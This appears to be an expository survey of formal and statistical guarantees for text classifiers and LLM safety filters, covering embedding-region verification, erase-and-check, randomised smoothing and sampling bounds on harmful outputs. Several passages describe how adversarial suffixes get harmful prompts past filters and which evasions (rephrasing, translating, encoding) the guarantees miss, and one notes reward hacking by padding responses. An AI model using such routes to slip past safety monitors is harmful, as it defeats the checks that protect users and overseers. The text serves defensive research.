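Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, use the term *embedding gap* for two related problems. Most vectors correspond to no sentence, and the embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, may place sentences with different meanings close together.

The safeNLP benchmark from the verification competition came out of this work and uses the same kind of region, a rotated box around the vectors of a sentence and its variants. The variants contain typing errors, repeated or missing words, or different wording. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presented the tool that prepares such data for existing verifiers. Ladner and colleagues suggest that verified classifiers of this kind could serve as filters for larger language systems.

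Casadio and colleagues used 3,400 questions about a chatbot's identity and 989 medical queries. They report the share of boxes that a verifier can prove and the share of newly generated variants that fall inside at least one box. Both shares matter because a proved box has no practical value if it contains no new sentences.

Very small regions are easy to verify but contain few sentences, possibly only the one at the centre. The verifier ERAN proved up to 99.6% of cubes extending 0.005 from a sentence's vector in each coordinate. A preprint of the paper, *NLP Verification* (2024), gives the volume of such a cube as 10⁻⁶⁰. Cubes ten times as wide contained up to 48% of the new variants, but ERAN proved far fewer of these larger cubes. Verification failed every time for a single box around all the sentences of a class, even though the researchers had trimmed the box to exclude sentences of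 the other class.

Trimming moves one face of the box inwards, just past the unwanted sentence, but variants of that sentence may remain inside. If the classifier labels those variants correctly, the proof must fail, so a more accurate classifier can be harder to verify on a box that still contains them.

Boxes built from variants have about the same volume as the wider cubes, but ERAN proved more of the boxes, up to 50.09%. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved up to 66.83%, with the highest figure for boxes built by repeating characters. Boxes built by changing whole words contained the most new variants, up to 47.67%, while boxes built from a language model's paraphrases contained 28.74%.

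Adversarial training inside the boxes raised the share of proofs to as much as 83.48% for medical queries and 45.87% for identity questions. Adding the variants to the training data instead lowered the share, although the resulting classifiers were about as accurate.

The proofs cover less than 47.67% of the new variants, because that figure includes variants inside boxes that the verifier failed to prove. The same kinds of automatic changes also produced both the new variants and the boxes, so sentences that people write themselves may fall outside the boxes more often.

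A proof can even guarantee the wrong answer. One sentence in the identity dataset tells the chatbot that the user likes chatting to humans and asks whether it is human. A language model rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which no longer asks about identity. If the vector of the new sentence lies in the proved box, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it. The verifier can't detect this error because the specification itself is wrong.

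A tighter region would leave less room for such intruders. The tightest convex region is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the recorded vectors. Casadio and colleagues rule it out because constructing it takes on the order of q^(m/2) steps for q vectors with m coordinates, or about 5 trillion for seven vectors with 30 coordinates. But a verifier could avoid this construction by treating the seven weights as the inputs and computing the vector from them, which adds only one linear layer to the network. A smaller region would still miss any rephrasing whose vector lies outside it.

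### Word substitutions

If each word has a fixed list of permitted replacements, the set of texts is finite and precisely defined. For a 20-word sentence with four replacements per word, allowing at most two changes gives 3,121 texts, and a developer can run the classifier on all of them. Allowing up to five changes gives about 17 million texts, and setting no limit gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

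A verifier can avoid checking the texts one by one by turning the lists into boxes. At each position, it looks up the vectors of the original word and its replacements and records the lowest and highest value of every coordinate. Twenty boxes together contain all 95 trillion texts, and the verifier propagates them through the network with interval or linear bounds. Casadio and colleagues credit 2019 work by Jia and colleagues with using interval bounds this way to certify text classifiers.

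The boxes include points that match no permitted word. Suppose a position allows two words with the vectors (0.6, 0) and (1, 0.4), and the score is the first coordinate minus the second. Both words score 0.6, but the box also contains (0.6, 0.4), which scores 0.2. If a text has 20 such positions and the classifier adds their scores, every permitted text scores 12, but the lower bound from the boxes is 4.

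The verifier can avoid this particular loss by applying the network's first linear layer to each word before it records the lowest and highest values. In the example, both words then give exactly 0.6. If the score is just a sum of separate contributions from each word, with five choices at each of 20 positions, 100 small calculations give the exact minimum over all 95 trillion texts. But a transformer's score isn't such a sum, so its bounds still loosen from layer to layer.

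Someone also has to write the lists, and the guarantee doesn't cover phrases missing from them. If a listed replacement changes the meaning, the desired property may be false. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, give an example in which a language model judges an airline's response to delays, and replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" changes the model's verdict from positive to mixed. They present this as an error, but a reader could reasonably think "polite" is weaker praise.

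### Inserted text: erase-and-check

Many attacks leave a harmful request intact and add tokens that confuse the model. In one published attack, 20 added tokens reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of that length. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that covers all of them with 21 checks.

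Their procedure, *erase-and-check*, wraps an existing safety filter:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose an attacker appends six tokens to a harmful prompt P. Removing those six tokens leaves exactly P, so if the filter flags P, the procedure flags the attacked prompt. This holds for any suffix of at most d tokens.

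The same argument works for a filter with a numerical score s. If the procedure outputs s*, the highest score among all the versions it checks, then for every suffix a of at most d tokens

s*(P + a) ≥ s(P)

This bound uses no information about the filter's weights, so it doesn't loosen with depth and holds for a filter of any size. It also applies to the deployed model, including its rounding, as long as the filter always gives the same text the same score. The developers have changed the monitor so that the property follows from its construction, rather than proving that the original monitor has it.

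Running the filter on harmful prompts without any attack gives the certified detection rate. Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to act as the filter, and it detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection. Erase-and-check therefore detects at least 92% of them when any suffix of up to 20 tokens is added. Llama 2's answers are partly random, so this rate is an average over them. A much smaller model, DistilBERT, detected all 120 harmful test prompts after training on others from the same collection.

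When DistilBERT checked only the full text, attacks with 20-token suffixes got every harmful prompt past it. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions restored detection to more than 90%, but without a guarantee, because the sample may not include the version with exactly the suffix removed.

#### What the extra checks cost

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker may only add a suffix, the procedure needs d + 1 checks. If the attacker may insert one block anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try removing every block of up to d tokens, which takes 1,811 checks for an input of 100 tokens with d = 20. If the added tokens may be scattered, it has to try removing every subset of up to 20 tokens, and there are more than 10²⁰ of these. With DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens, but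 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

Each check adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt. If each of 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the procedure would flag 19% of harmless prompts. In the experiments, the procedure labelled at least 97% of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The checks are not independent, and to prevent false alarms the developers told Llama 2 to treat short or incomplete requests as harmless and trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts.

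Even a 3% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the Llama 2 version would correctly flag about 92 out of 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 3,000.

The rate could be worse in actual use. ChatGPT wrote the harmless test prompts, on subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie's life. They averaged about 15 tokens, so removing 20 tokens often left nothing to check. A longer prompt would produce more versions that might trigger the filter. Some requests also become harmful when shortened. Removing the last word of "Explain how to build a bomb shelter" leaves a request that a filter should flag.

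#### What an attacker can still do

The guarantee assumes that the attacker keeps the original request word for word. It does not apply if the attacker rephrases, translates or encodes the request, and Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. An attacker can also start with one of the 8% of requests that Llama 2 misses, which need no suffix.

A similar construction could limit how much a policy gains by padding its responses. Suppose a reward model scored each response by the lowest reward among the versions with up to d tokens removed from the end. Adding up to d tokens could then never raise the score above the original reward of the unpadded response. But the same limit would apply to a useful closing sentence. Cutting off a good response also usually makes it worse, so the score would often be the reward of an unfinished version and could become a poor guide to quality.

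### Majority votes over random edits

*Randomised smoothing* also wraps an existing classifier. It makes many randomly edited copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common verdict. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original classifier, which may still change its verdict after a single edit. A developer who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the smoothed classifier.

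In a basic version for text, the system keeps s of the n words, chosen at random, and masks the others. Suppose an attacker changes d words. If the system happens to mask all of them, the masked text is the same as it would have been without the attack, and so is the verdict. The attack can therefore change only those votes in which at least one altered word remains visible. The probability of this is

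Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. If the harmful class receives a share p of the votes on the original text, it receives at least p − Δ after the attack. With two classes, it keeps its majority as long as p − Δ > 0.5.

For a text of 20 words, the certificate depends strongly on how many words stay visible. The last column assumes that 95% of the votes on the original text are for the harmful class.

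| Words kept | Δ for one changed word | Changed words the vote provably withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 5 |

To withstand five changes, the classifier must recognise the harmful text from two words in 95% of cases. A few telling words may be enough for some topics, but a request that is harmful only because of how its words combine would probably get few votes as harmful.

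The true share of votes is unknown, so the system calculates a statistical lower limit from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, even if the vote is unanimous, the sample must contain at least 59 edited versions for the lower limit to reach 0.95. But the method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with models far too large for bound propagation.

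Wang and colleagues report that CluCERT gives larger certified radii with less computation than earlier methods on several tasks, including defence against jailbreaks. A language model first ranks the words of the text by importance and discards the least important. CluCERT then masks some of the remaining words and fills the gaps with similar words found in a dictionary or by comparing word vectors. It groups the edited texts by meaning and takes votes only from the largest group, on the assumption that the others have drifted from the original meaning.

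Some of these steps change what the certificate means. The radius counts changed words in the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, where one edit could change which words the language model keeps. The basic argument also requires that a masked word have no influence on the edited text. If the system fills a gap with a synonym of the original word, an attacker who changes that word also changes the possible synonyms. With grouping, an edit may change which group is largest, and the bound does not account for this.

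The bound also multiplies Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that represents the stability of the replacements. With two words kept and 95% of the votes, γ = 1 gives the radius of 5 from the table, while γ = 0.5 gives 13 out of 20 words. The guarantee therefore depends on the evidence that the chosen γ is valid for every permitted attack.

Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with a majority vote over the same shortened prompts. The majority vote withstands a suffix of at most d/2 tokens, provided the suffix also has fewer tokens than the number of versions of the original prompt that the filter flags. If the filter flags only six versions, the limit is five tokens. Erase-and-check needs only one flagged version, so it withstands suffixes of up to d tokens. One is enough because erase-and-check protects only against missed harmful prompts, whereas a majority vote can also protect verdicts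 that a prompt is safe.

### Limits on how often a model fails

Sampling can also bound how often something goes wrong, without any set of permitted edits. Suppose a developer draws n independent samples and none of them is a failure. If the true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

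p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This is the simplest case of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a method from 1934 that also handles samples with failures. A limit of 1% on the failure rate takes about 300 samples without a failure, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the interval to the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. The randomness comes from the model's choice of words. In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed a total of 1,000 generated tokens. No sampled response was harmful, and the upper limits on the probability ranged from 3.8% to 5.2%, depending on the sampling settings. For another model, Phi-4, the same budget gave limits of about 25% to 28% on a similar prompt,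 which corresponds to only about a dozen responses.

When no sampled response is harmful, the lower limit is zero. Their main contribution is a better lower limit, which they obtain by searching for harmful responses instead of waiting for one to appear. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a search finds several different harmful responses, the sum of their probabilities is a lower limit that holds with certainty, rather than at some confidence level. The search can also stop as soon as the beginning of a response is harmful, since every continuation then counts as harmful too.

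The search chooses where to look by comparing the model's hidden states with a direction that separates harmful from harmless responses, much as a linear probe does. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less, but the limit is still valid. For Llama 3.2 3B, the best lower limit in this experiment was about 6 in 10 million, at settings where the upper limit was 4.9%, so the true probability could be anywhere in a range of almost five orders of magnitude. The lower limit fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ when the researchers reduced the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.2, which makes the model choose likely words more consistently.

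All these limits depend on the judge used to label responses as harmful. In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of three terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful. A monitoring classifier could replace the list, but the classifier's mistakes would then affect the limits. The results also apply to only one prompt, and an attacker could send a different one.

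Developers can use the same interval for the monitor itself, with labelled texts as the samples. If they try many versions of a monitor and choose the best one, they must allow for the chance that it scored well by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) makes this correction for guardrails in which a language model follows a written judging prompt. It computes a bound for every candidate prompt on reserved data and divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. With 120 harmful texts and no misses, the upper limit on a single candidate's miss rate is 2.5%. If that candidate was one of 100, the limit is 6.1%.

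The table compares the guarantees and the computation each one requires. In it, n is the number of tokens in the input and d is the number of changes allowed.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around variants | Every vector in the box, and every text whose vector lies there | The embedding model keeps different meanings apart | One verifier run per box |
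| Word-substitution boxes | Every combination of listed replacements | The replacements keep the correct label unchanged | One pass of bounds, which loosen with depth |
| Erase-and-check | Every insertion of up to d tokens | The filter flags the original request, which stays intact | d + 1 checks for a suffix, about nd for one block; more false alarms |
| Randomised smoothing | Every text with up to d changed words, at a stated confidence | The random edits hide the changed words as the formula requires | Dozens of classifier runs or more per text |
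| Clopper–Pearson interval | The failure rate over a stated distribution, at a stated confidence | Independent samples and a correct judge | About 3/p samples to show a rate below p |

Some of these guarantees can be combined. DistilBERT detected all 120 harmful test prompts, so the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its miss rate is 2.5%. Erase-and-check with this classifier would therefore detect at least 97.5% of harmful prompts from the same distribution, with 95% confidence, even if an attacker added the worst possible suffix of up to d tokens to each one. The guarantee allows the attacker to choose only the suffix, and the requests themselves must still resemble those in AdvBench.
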